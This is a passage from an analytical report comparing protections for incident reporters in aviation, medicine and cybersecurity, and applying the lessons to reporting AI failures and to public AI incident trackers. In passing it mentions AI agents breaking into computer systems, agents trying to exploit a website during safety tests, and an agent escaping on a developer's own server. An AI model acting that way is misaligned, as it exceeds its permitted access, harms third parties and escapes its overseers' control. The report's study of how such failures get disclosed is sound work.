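Other schemes protect reporters differently. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), aviation staff must report occurrences that pose a significant risk and may report others voluntarily. Employers, national authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency each run reporting systems. Employers analyse the reports they receive and send results to the authority, and a central European database collects the information without the names of those involved. The regulation's stated purpose is to improve safety, not to attribute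 blame or liability.

An employer that receives a report may know who made the mistake, so hiding the reporter's identity from a regulator is not enough. The EU therefore requires employers to adopt just culture rules. The United Kingdom kept this regulation after leaving the EU, and *Article 16 Protection of the information source* in the British version sets out when people lose protection. They lose it for wilful misconduct, or for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

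Reynard, defending his own voluntary scheme, argued that compulsory schemes collect more but shallower reports, because people who doubt how the recipient will use a report just fill in the blanks. The EU tries to avoid this problem by offering both compulsory and voluntary channels. A European Commission review, available on EU Monitor, found that all member states had procedures for making reports anonymous, but that readers could still work out who was involved from the circumstances, especially in small organisations. The review could not reach a firm conclusion about employers' just culture rules.

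In medicine, a patient may sue over the reported event. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, agreed with NASA in 2000 to create a copy of ASRS. Connell partly credits the copy's growth to a law that protects the department's data from discovery. Congress later gave other hospitals and doctors comparable protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that the federal government lists for this purpose. The analysis is then privileged, so plaintiffs generally can't obtain it through discovery or use it in court. The privilege does not cover original medical records, which an injured patient can still use to sue. Schwarcz and colleagues proposed a similar division for cyber breaches.

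The table compares the parts of these schemes and shows what is likely to go wrong without each one.

| Part | ASRS | EU regulation | Patient safety organisations | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted recipient | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | Employer, national authority or EU agency | Outside body that works with the hospital | People fear that their report will start a case against them |
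| Hidden identity | NASA deletes names after analysis | Databases leave out names | Confidentiality rules | Reporters risk reprisals |
| Limits on punishment | Evidence bar and waiver | Just culture | Privilege, but no immunity for the error itself | Reporters leave out their own mistakes |
| Protection in lawsuits | No specific privilege, but NASA destroys originals | Limits on using reports to assign liability | Privilege for the analysis | Lawyers discourage written explanations |
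| Exclusions | Accidents and crimes; no waiver for deliberate violations | Wilful misconduct and severe disregard of risk | Original medical records | The scheme shields serious wrongdoing and loses political support |
| Feedback | Alerts, database and CALLBACK | News of follow-up action | Advice to hospitals | People stop seeing any point in reporting |

People disagree about which of ASRS's protections matters most. In 1979, aviation groups called the waiver an "absolutely critical incentive". Reynard thought that a scheme might succeed without a waiver, but that the bar on using reports as evidence was essential. The FAA's own programme had a waiver but failed to attract many reports, which supports part of Reynard's view. But the 1979 compromise kept a waiver in place, so nobody found out whether ASRS could work without one.

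The 10-day deadline also matters because it often forces pilots to decide whether to report before they know if the FAA has noticed the violation. If they could file at any time, they could wait to find out and report only if it had.

An independent scheme also has advantages over one that a company runs itself. Many US airlines have internal programmes in which the FAA offers pilots limited immunity. According to NASA's paper, these programmes can find problems specific to one airline and fix them cheaply, but managers may suppress embarrassing information, and other airlines learn nothing unless the company shares its reports. Most airlines with such programmes supported sending the reports to ASRS. AI companies that follow McGregor's advice to collect incident reports internally would need a similar independent body to send them to.

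### What does not carry over to AI

The FAA can stop pilots from working by suspending their licences, so a promise not to suspend them is a strong incentive to report. AI engineers don't need a licence and may worry more about being fired, which an aviation-style waiver would not prevent. The EU's rules for employers would probably help them more.

Aviation has a precedent for protecting companies. Some airlines routinely collect flight data through FAA-approved programmes. Under a Department of Transportation rule, the FAA will not use this data in enforcement actions against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, airlines must give the FAA aggregate data so that it can monitor safety trends. What an AI developer could offer from its logs is closer to this flight data than to a pilot's personal account.

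Another important difference is that air traffic controllers can track an aircraft on radar, and other crews may see it too. According to Air Facts Journal, the FAA usually has other information about an incident that leads it to investigate. A pilot therefore has good reason to file before someone else comes forward. Nothing comparable tracks an AI agent on its developer's own servers, so the developer has less reason to file quickly.

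Removing names protects reporters better when there are many operators. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports with ASRS in February 2026, so it can be hard to trace one after NASA removes the names. With so few frontier developers, removing names offers much less protection. Deleting the model's name too would help hide the company, but it would make the report less useful to everyone who uses that model. Aviation organisations won a similar concession on aircraft models in the 1970s, but it evidently did not last, since NASA now searches its database for problems with particular types such as the Boeing 737. The aviation approach suits deployers better. Far more hospitals use AI than companies train frontier models, so a hospital's report would be easier to disguise.

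Pilots also fly the same standard approaches with the same charts, so a warning about one approach can help the next crew directly. AI agents often receive open-ended tasks, and developers replace their models frequently, so a lesson may soon go out of date. But thousands of deployers may use the same model at once, and a flaw in it could recur more exactly than a human mistake. A warning to all of them could be very useful while the model remains in service.

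ASRS also depends on people explaining their own errors. Reynard reported that more than 70% of reports involved human errors, which most reporters admitted frankly. An engineer who reports an AI agent's failure did not make the agent's decisions and may have to reconstruct them from logs. The logs can be long and include customers' data or details of the company's systems, so they are much harder to de-identify than a pilot's description of a bad descent.

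Finally, the exclusion for crimes would cause problems when AI agents break into other people's computers. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to an Australian version of ASRS with the same exclusions, the recipient might have had to send the report to the police with the company's name on it, because the break-in may have been a crime. An AI scheme would need to decide how to treat such break-ins before a company had one to report.

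## What happened in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity when reporters were protected

The figures that look best for blame-free reporting come from Danish air traffic control. In 2000, the chairman of Denmark's air traffic controllers' association said on prime-time television that fear of punishment kept controllers from reporting losses of separation, in which two aircraft fly closer together than the rules allow. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, which draws on an account by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at the national air traffic control provider, Naviair, describes the problem and parliament's response, a new law that came into force in August 2001. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists.

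That is a 65-fold increase, but it is not a 65-fold increase in candour.

### Denmark changed several things at once

Under the Danish law, controllers who report an event within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined for it, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from the freedom of information act, and anyone who breaches their confidentiality commits an offence. An employer can still retrain controllers or take them off duty, but only to restore their competence or maintain flight safety.

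The same law made reporting compulsory, and people who fail to report can be fined. We therefore can't tell from Denmark's experience what either immunity or the duty to report would have done alone. In the earlier formula, the law cut the penalty for reporting (*s*) to nearly nothing and raised the penalty for silence (*S*).

It probably also raised the chance of detection (*p*), because pilots have the same duty to report as controllers. Suppose a controller's mistake brings two aircraft too close together and one of the pilots reports it. According to SKYbrary, the pilot's report will not incriminate the controller as long as the controller reports it too. A controller who stays silent is relying on the pilot to do the same, even though the pilot could be fined for not reporting.

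The count also rose because the law required people to report more kinds of event. The regulator gave controllers a new list of reportable events, many of which would embarrass nobody. It included failures of radio and surveillance equipment as well as losses of separation. For losses of separation alone, GAIN Working Group E give a much smaller rise, from 15 reports to between 40 and 50. This figure is a better measure of candour because it compares the same kind of event before and after the law, and controllers had been hiding events of that kind. Real losses of separation are unlikely to have tripled in a year, especially as European air traffic dipped after the attacks of September 2001. But the figure covers only one year in one small country, and the rise may partly reflect Naviair's new department of six investigators and recording specialists, who told reporters what came of their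 reports.

Pilots provide a second comparison because they had also filed reports under the old system, which gave them no protection from prosecution and let journalists get the reports on request. Denmark told an international conference in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) that pilots' reports had risen by more than 75%. The government received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About 24% of them, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control, which is reasonably close to Naviair's own count. The government credited the new system as a whole for the increase, but it had an obvious interest in saying that its law had worked.

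Some of the new reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the authorities and air traffic control acted on them.

New Zealand tried something similar without changing the law. Its aviation authority already required reports and normally could not use them to prosecute, except when someone had caused "unnecessary danger". From about 2000 the authority chose to apply this exception only to recklessness. Other sections of the aviation act still made carelessness an offence, however, and the authority admitted that it could not fully convince pilots that its director would always be lenient. It thought this was why many of them hesitated to report. GAIN Working Group E gives no figures for New Zealand, so this is only the opinion of the authority, which wanted parliament to amend the act. Still, pilots have good reason to trust a statute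 more than an official's discretion, since the next official may be less lenient.

### What happened when the FAA narrowed its waiver

The United States, by contrast, reduced protection in July 1979, when the FAA limited its waiver to the person who filed the ASRS report. If people had been reporting because of the waiver, the number of reports should have fallen.

Many people expected this. When the FAA's administrator first proposed abolishing the waiver altogether, the president of the Air Line Pilots Association said that no pilot or controller would provide detailed information and then let the agency build a case against them. He seems to have misunderstood the proposal, as Eisenbraun points out, because the FAA would still not have seen the reports. But pilots who made the same mistake might have stopped reporting.

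Reporting to ASRS may have dropped by up to about a fifth after the change, but the totals show no collapse. ASRS had received over 17,000 reports by mid-1979, about 5,400 a year. Finlayson and Ims (1983), who assessed ASRS for the US nuclear regulator in *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, put the total at over 32,000 in a manuscript they completed in January 1983. That leaves about 15,000 reports after the change, or between 4,200 and 5,000 a year, depending on how many months before completing the manuscript they took the count.

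Even a drop of that size might have had nothing to do with the waiver. Controllers had filed 44.5% of the early reports, and in August 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers for going on strike. With far fewer experienced controllers and fewer flights, the number of reports would have fallen under any rules.

The total number of reports could also stay up while the number of events covered fell. Each person involved in an event now had to file separately, and Eisenbraun predicted that this would bring in more reports per event. He also worried about people who had a violation on their record and could no longer use the waiver. Nobody seems to have counted events separately from reports at the time, so his prediction is hard to check.

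Two other episodes suggest that an independent recipient was the part of the protection that mattered most. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran its own scheme for reporting near collisions, with immunity for reporters. According to testimony that Eisenbraun cites, the agency withdrew the immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the scheme closed because the reports it received were useless. The witness was trying to save the ASRS waiver, though, and Finlayson and Ims give a different account, in which pilots were apathetic from the start because they never believed in the immunity. Either way, the scheme lacked an independent recipient. Eisenbraun says reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over the FAA's later programme in 1976, though new support from aviation organisations probably helped too.

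NASA still received the reports after 1979, so the change shows only how a narrower waiver affected people who could still report in confidence. Safety researchers Dekker and Laursen find that confidential reports are typically more candid than other kinds. They also describe schemes in which reporting fell dramatically or stopped completely when court proceedings threatened to expose contributors. ASRS has not faced this problem, since Finlayson and Ims found no known breach of confidentiality in its first 32,000 reports.

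After 1979 the waiver stayed much the same, but reporting rose sevenfold. By the late 1990s ASRS was receiving about 32,000 reports a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and Connell later put the figure at about 38,000. More flights and greater awareness of the scheme probably explain much of this. In 1979 an advisory committee had complained that few people other than professional pilots and controllers knew enough about it. Since reporting rose this much with little change in protection, there is reason not to read too much into the Danish figures.

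### Controllers and their employer

The FAA employs American controllers, which gave them another reason not to report mistakes. ASRS could hide a controller's name, but a supervisor might learn of the mistake another way. The FAA later set up the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which lets controllers report mistakes without being disciplined at work and passes the reports on to ASRS.

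Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that controllers sent 8,077 reports directly to ASRS between 2001 and 2011, with a peak of 1,689 in 2006. It also reports that ASRS received another 17,216 through ATSAP in little more than two years from late 2009, or more than 7,000 a year. Direct reports fell to 56 in 2011, so some controllers switched to ATSAP. But the switch can account for only a small part of the increase, because even at their peak direct reports were far fewer than 7,000 a year.

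The air traffic controllers' case is probably the closest match in aviation to the position of an engineer at an AI company. The effect of protecting reporters is hard to separate out, though, because the FAA and the controllers' union also promoted the new programme heavily and made it part of the job.

It also led to disagreement over why recorded errors had increased. Between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, the number of errors attributed to controllers rose by more than 50%. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting, through the new voluntary programme and automated detection. *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), by the transport department's inspector general, linked it partly to a rise in actual errors. An agency that has just introduced blame-free reporting can present almost any increase in errors as a sign of better reporting.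 Radar records could help to establish how much of the increase was real.

Blame-free schemes also mostly add reports of minor events, which may be a poor guide to serious ones. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* describes a study by Wright of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railway staff. Wright separated near misses, such as a train overshooting a platform, from unsafe acts, such as a driver testing the brakes in a way that gave a misleading result. Organisational and managerial problems made up 54% of the causes of unsafe acts but only 30% of those of near misses. Technical faults made up about 1% of the causes of unsafe acts and 21% of those of near misses. If the causes differ this much between two kinds of minor event, fixing the most commonly reported problems may do little to prevent a crash. The study was small, and Wright's broader claim about accidents needs more evidence.

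### Why nurses and hospitals miss so much harm

The link between fear and reporting is easier to study in hospitals, because researchers can check patients' records for errors that nobody reported. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) studied medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. The units whose nurses rated their managers and colleagues highest had the most detected errors, although she had expected the best-run units to have the fewest. Rates of detected errors varied about tenfold across the units.

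Edmondson proposed that nurses in the well-run units were more willing to talk about mistakes. To test this, a second researcher observed the units, interviewed the staff and ranked the units by how open they seemed. He knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, but his ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. In the units with few detected errors, nurses expected to get into trouble.

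The study measures how many errors came to light within a unit, which depends on both detection and reporting, but not what anyone told patients. With only eight units and no experiment, it can't rule out that the open units also made more mistakes, perhaps because they had sicker patients. All the units were subject to the same liability rules and, within each hospital, the same official procedures, so they differed mainly in how the nurse in charge reacted to bad news, which a formal promise of immunity doesn't address.

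*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the US health department's inspector general, tested how much harm hospitals were recording. Doctors first identified harmful events by reviewing the records of a sample of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had recorded the same events, and found that the systems had captured about 14% of them. The estimated share captured for aircraft collisions with wildlife is far higher, at 91%.

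Hospital administrators said that in about three-fifths of all the events, staff probably had not thought of what happened as something to report. For example, a nurse might have seen a patient's bad reaction to a correctly prescribed drug as a known side effect. In another quarter of the events, they said, staff usually reported that kind of event but hadn't this time. Fear was not the main explanation they gave, though administrators may not be the best judges of how frightened their staff are. If they are even roughly right, immunity would not recover most of the missing reports, but a clear list of reportable events, like the one Danish controllers received, might recover many of them.

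Hospitals made few changes in response to the reports they received. Of 293 harmful events in the study, staff had reported 40, and hospitals had investigated 28 and changed a policy or practice after 5. Cost is part of the reason. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* cites an estimate that ASRS spent about $3m a year analysing 30,000 reports, or $100 each. That is cheap for a single report, but the total would be high in health care, where Britain's National Health Service alone was thought to have 850,000 harmful events a year.

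### What doctors tell patients

A hospital can know about an error without telling the patient. In *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients*, Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in the two countries to examine whether the threat of being sued discourages doctors from disclosing errors. Canadian doctors face fewer lawsuits than American ones, so if liability were the main obstacle, Canadians should be much more open.

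The answers were similar. Almost all the doctors (98%) supported telling patients about serious errors, and 58% said they had done so at least once. Canadians were somewhat more supportive, but doctors' support was unrelated to how likely they thought they were to be sued. The researchers suggested that the culture of medicine might be a greater barrier to disclosure than the law.

That may give the law too much credit. The survey measures attitudes and recollections, and supporting honesty is easy in a questionnaire. A companion study by the same group, *Choosing Your Words Carefully* (2006), described specific errors to the doctors and asked what they would tell the patient. Only 42% would say outright that an error had occurred, and most of the others would mention the harm but not the mistake. Doctors were also more likely to mention the error if the patient could easily have noticed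 it (51%) than if the patient probably wouldn't (32%). The formula predicts this when the chance of detection is low, and the pattern appeared even though the doctors were only answering a survey.

A doctor who tells a patient that there was a complication, but not what caused it, has disclosed something without being candid. Asking only whether the doctor "disclosed" misses this difference. AI companies can also describe the damage from a failure without giving its cause.

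### Apologies and lawsuits

In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's health system began investigating when something went wrong, telling patients what it had found, and offering an apology and compensation if its care had been at fault. If it thought the care had been reasonable, it defended itself in court. No new law protected it, and it feared that honesty would be expensive, but it took the risk.

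*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compares a hospital's claims before and after it introduced the program, using data from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.1 to 0.8. The hospital also resolved claims faster and spent less on them.

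These results concern litigation and don't show that staff reported more errors or that patients heard fuller accounts, although the programme required the hospital to talk to patients. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during its later years. A later study of similar programmes in Massachusetts did use comparison hospitals. Trends in claims and legal costs were better at some of the hospitals with programmes, and liability did not get significantly worse at any of them. The studies suggest that disclosure did not cause the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers had feared, and may have reduced them.

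Most US states have tried to encourage doctors to apologize by preventing patients from using apologies as evidence. These apology laws usually offer weak protection. Many cover only expressions of sympathy, so a doctor can safely say "I'm sorry you're in pain", but "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong dose" may still be used in court.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested the apology laws in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, using insurance records covering about 90% of the US doctors in one specialty. The laws did not reduce lawsuits. They made no substantial difference for surgeons, and for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, they increased both the probability of being sued and the average payment. A likely reason for the difference is that surgical errors are often obvious, whereas a patient may not know that a doctor missed a diagnosis until the doctor apologises. The law keeps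 the apology out of court, but the patient now knows about the error, and the patient's lawyer can look for other evidence.

By contrast, Ho and Liu (2011), in *Does Sorry Work?*, found that apology laws led to faster settlements in cases with the most severe injuries. Neither study counted apologies, so the laws may have failed because doctors still said nothing, or they may have made doctors more candid, which led to the extra lawsuits. The second outcome would be good for a patient who deserved compensation.

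Michigan gave patients an explanation and often money, whereas the apology laws gave doctors some protection and patients nothing. Legal protection for what an AI company says when it discloses a failure will likewise not help the company much if the disclosure is how the people it harmed first learn that they have a claim.

### Companies that share cyber threats

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a better test of protection for companies. It encourages US companies to share "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address an attacker used or the fingerprint of a malicious file, with each other and the government.

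According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, a company that follows the act's rules has limited liability for sharing information and does not lose legal privileges by sharing it. The public can't obtain the information under the Freedom of Information Act, and an antitrust exemption lets competitors share it without being accused of collusion. These protections cover much of what worried the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed.

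The federal government built Automated Indicator Sharing to pass cyber threat indicators between computers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* notes that companies can also report manually, or share among themselves and have an industry organisation pass the information to the government.

Use of the federal system fell sharply while the law was in force. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it had dropped by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. This was partly because a federal agency that had been an important contributor stopped sharing over security concerns. The cybersecurity agency that ran the system also had no proper strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. An earlier review by the same office had found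 that many indicators lacked enough context for anyone to act on them.

The system did not give people a good enough reason to use it. These problems had little to do with liability, since a federal agency would not leave for fear of an antitrust suit, and the legal protections were the same in 2022 as in 2020. Reynard had warned that pilots would stop filing reports if they saw no results, and companies seem to do the same.

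The protections may still have helped despite the fall. The inspector general counted sharing through only one channel, and companies may have used others under the same law. Without the protections, they might have shared even less.

Congress has since let the act lapse twice. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and for six weeks companies had no legal protection for sharing, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Congress restored it, then let it lapse again at the end of January 2026. President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that was retroactive to the original expiry, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. In late September the House passed a funding bill that would extend the act until 11 December 2026, and Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that Trump was expected to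 sign it.

Comparing how much companies shared before, during and after the first lapse should show how much they value legal protection, because in October 2025 they could not have known that Congress would later protect them retroactively. The repeated deadlines are also a problem, since a lawyer deciding whether to approve a long-term sharing agreement has to consider that the protection might disappear in a few weeks.

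For AI, the act's more serious limitation is that it covers indicators, which describe what an attacker did and seldom reveal that the company sharing them was careless. A report that a developer's own agent broke into someone's network is much closer to a pilot's report of their own mistake. Experience under the act shows that companies will not necessarily share even fairly harmless information when the law protects them, so we should expect them to be more reluctant to share embarrassing information.

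### Which protections changed reporting

The cases measure different things, so the table separates evidence about reporting from evidence about candour to patients and lawsuits.

| Change or comparison | Who was protected | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish law of 2001 | Controllers and pilots | Reporting | Losses of separation up about threefold; pilots' reports up over 75% |
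| Narrower ASRS waiver, 1979 | Pilots and controllers | Reporting | No collapse; possibly a modest fall |
| ATSAP | Controllers, from their employer | Reporting | Several times more reports |
| Open and punitive nursing units | Nurses, informally | Errors detected | More in open units |
| US and Canadian doctors | Canadians, by fewer lawsuits | Attitudes to candour | Little difference |
| Michigan programme | Nobody, by law | Litigation | Fewer claims and lawsuits |
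| Apology laws | Doctors | Litigation | No fall in lawsuits in the largest specialty study |
| Cybersecurity act of 2015 | Companies | Sharing through one system | 93% fall from 2020 to 2022 |

Protection from discipline has the best record. It persuaded front-line staff to report when they already knew they had made a mistake and feared a particular boss or regulator. Their trust in whoever received the report also helped. The size of the penalty waiver seems to have mattered less, at least in the United States, where the FAA reduced it in 1979 without obvious damage. I would not assume the same for a scheme with no waiver, or for one that the regulator runs itself, because the 1979 change tested neither.

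Protecting reporters did little where something else kept them from reporting. Hospital staff who don't recognise an event as reportable will not report it, however safe they feel, and doctors who find an error hard to talk about may stay vague even where lawsuits are rare. Companies were shielded from liability for sharing information about cyber threats, but the government's system gave them too little in return.

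None of these cases shows companies reporting their own serious failures because a law protected them. The Danish law comes closest to a design that might achieve this, but it covered individuals and fined them for not reporting. Another useful feature was that two people usually knew about each event and both had to report it. An AI law could copy this for cases where a developer's model fails at a hospital or a bank. If the developer and the deployer both had to report, and each kept its protection only by reporting, neither could safely count on the other's silence. This would not work for a failure inside the developer's own systems, where there is no second party who might report it.

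## What voluntary reporting of AI failures has produced

AI has no equivalent of ASRS. It has public trackers, which mostly collect failures journalists have already covered, and a few private exchanges where companies share information with each other. The trackers list thousands of incidents but can't protect a company that reports one. The exchanges promise confidentiality, but none seems to have published how many reports it receives.

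### How failures get into the public trackers

If a local newspaper reports that a delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter, a reader can submit the article through a form on the AI Incident Database's website. An editor decides whether the crash meets the database's definition of an incident, groups the article with any others about the same crash and gives the incident a number. The entry names the alleged developer, the deployer and the people or organisations harmed. In mid-November 2026 the highest incident number on the home page was 1828. According to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), the database held 6,173 reports in May, about four for each incident.

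Anyone can submit a report, but seven submitters had supplied over 70% of the 657 incidents in the database by May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. One of the seven was a catch-all for anonymous submissions, and the most prolific was Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database. The Guardian had published more of the articles in the database than any other outlet, followed by The Verge and The New York Times. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors come from civil society.

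AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works in much the same way, but it also accepts controversies in which the harm is debatable, such as Adobe's use of a competitor's images to train its image generator. It had 905 entries in May 2024, but its public data don't show who submitted them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,872 separate incidents across both trackers between 2016 and September 2026.

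The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to find events in the world's news, rather than relying on people to report them. The software groups articles about the same event and classifies each event as an incident or a hazard. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. They included a British man's use of ChatGPT to forge documents for a £154 million takeover bid, and Microsoft's lobbying against a US ban on Chinese data-centre parts, which the software classed as a hazard. Allmendinger and colleagues took 6,129 incidents from the monitor after merging duplicates and keeping only events in which AI had contributed to actual harm.

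The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) mainly collects flaws in models, datasets and systems. An entry might describe a way to make a chatbot reveal private data, even if nobody has yet used it to cause harm. AVID's volunteers also rely on public submissions. Its total can't meaningfully be added to those of the other databases, because one flaw could cause no incidents or thousands.

| Tracker | Who submits | How an entry gets in | Usual source | Latest count |
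|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, but mostly a few regular contributors | Editors review it | News articles | Highest incident number 1828 (November 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Anyone | Editors review it | News articles | 905 (May 2024) |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software finds the articles | Software classifies it | News articles | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
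| AVID | Anyone | Reviewers filter it | Technical findings about flaws | No comparable count of incidents |

### How often the responsible company reports

No published figure seems to exist for the share of entries that come from the organisation responsible for the failure. The closest comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who searched companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for incidents from three of the trackers. Of the 1,901 incidents they found involving a company that had filed both before and after the event, the company itself had reported 33, or 1.7%.

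Companies may have disclosed the other 98% elsewhere, such as in a blog post or to a regulator. Securities filings only have to cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one misleading AI-generated image in a Google search makes no difference to Alphabet's share price. The study also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any of the listed companies except Alphabet. These filings also aren't voluntary reports in the usual sense, since companies can face legal liability for misstatements in them. Still, the figure suggests that companies rarely volunteer a specific failure, even in documents meant to warn of risk.

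Companies are more willing to warn about failures in general. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which a system malfunctioned, made errors or came under attack. For harms to society, such as disinformation, the figure was 2%. The researchers think companies disclose a risk mainly when it could cost them money. But a company that mentions a risk hasn't necessarily admitted that anything went wrong. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that it had already had an incident involving one.

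Some recent entries in the AI Incident Database rest on statements from the deployer. On 9 November 2026 a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on the first day of a trial, and the city announced the crash and suspended the service. Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school and health provider in New York, told patients that a research study had used some of their health information without authorisation. The database entry links this use to AI tools. Neither case is good evidence of voluntary disclosure, because the city could hardly have hidden a crash on a public street with passengers aboard, and US privacy law often requires health providers to notify patients of such breaches. Anyone could have submitted the notices to the database once they were public.

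Victims of AI failures sometimes report them too. The same page listed an account from the research organisation Epoch AI, which said AI agents had tried to exploit its website during another company's safety tests. Epoch didn't name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved.

### Why the totals keep rising

The AI Incident Database had 657 incidents in May 2024 and 962 in March 2025, and its incident numbering has since passed 1,800. These totals are cumulative, so they would rise even if harm were becoming less common. The number of new entries also depends on much more than the number of failures, so the increase does not measure how much more harm AI is causing.

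*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and an entry in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, fewer than 2% would enter the database. A fatal self-driving car crash gets through easily, but an agent's escape on a developer's own server may never be noticed.

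Protecting people who report would mainly affect one of the six filters. It might also help with record-keeping, since the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed discouraged written reports that could end up in court. But the number of entries would also double if twice as many journalists covered AI.

Editors' choices also affect which incidents are recorded. Between May and July 2026 the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents, at least 15 of them concerning Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of AI-generated election videos led him to search back through the local press. Other incidents in the batch were years old, including Google's failure to send urgent warnings to millions of people before an earthquake in Türkiye in February 2023. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often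 harm occurs.

Rising incident totals may also understate the increase in harm. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers might use these data, public interest in AI increases the number of incidents people report, but individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. A chatbot inventing a court case was news in 2023, but by 2026 there were so many such cases that journalists had less reason to write about each one. We can't tell from the totals alone whether they understate the increase.

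Some harms never produce an event that a journalist could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents in three trackers that involved children and found that every account came through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. The trackers will include a lawsuit over a child's death but probably not a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot.

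The OECD partly corrects for press attention by comparing incidents with all the AI news its software finds. Its monitor shows that incidents have fallen as a share of that news, while the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* describes the share as stable. Either way, incidents haven't grown faster than coverage of AI. The share doesn't measure safety, though, because a month with several big product launches would lower it even if AI systems were hurting more people. It would be better to compare incidents with how much people use the technology, such as the miles self-driving cars travel. McGregor uses this example to show how total harm could increase while each mile became safer.

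### What the entries leave out

A tracker could still help engineers if its entries explained why systems failed, but they seldom do. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025 and their 4,743 associated reports in *From Incidents to Insights*. They accept earlier researchers' criticism that news articles usually lack the technical detail developers would need to avoid repeating a mistake. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about agents, whose failures are hard to explain without activity logs and details of the system and its tools. The public databases don't collect any of this information.

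Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including some in the company's organisation and culture. He could do this because official investigators had examined the crash and published their findings. Journalists don't have the access that investigators do, and most entries describe incidents that no investigator has examined.

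The AI Incident Database has tried to get explanations from the companies themselves. Since 2023, its editors have tagged public responses in which developers and deployers can explain what happened, why, and how they will prevent it from happening again. Only 5.8% of incidents added since then had a tagged response. Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, and found that 97% of the reports didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Others quoted a company spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame someone else. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors at a hospital than its developer had advertised, and the developer responded that customers could adjust the model.

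Only five reports were official responses volunteered by a company. One was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had run into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, and a third came from Google after its Gemini model produced images of racially diverse Nazis. In each case the company could hardly have denied the failure. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to learn from what had happened but didn't say what they had learned or would do differently.

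Companies that both developed and deployed the system accounted for about 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a response, even though nobody else could share the blame. The researchers also think organisations may get better responses than individuals do. Microsoft opened an investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation, but it responded to users of its Tay chatbot with a blog post. With so few responses, this is only suggestive. Companies with no recorded response may also have fixed the problem without telling anyone. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to AI incidents, has the same limitation because it relies on news reports.

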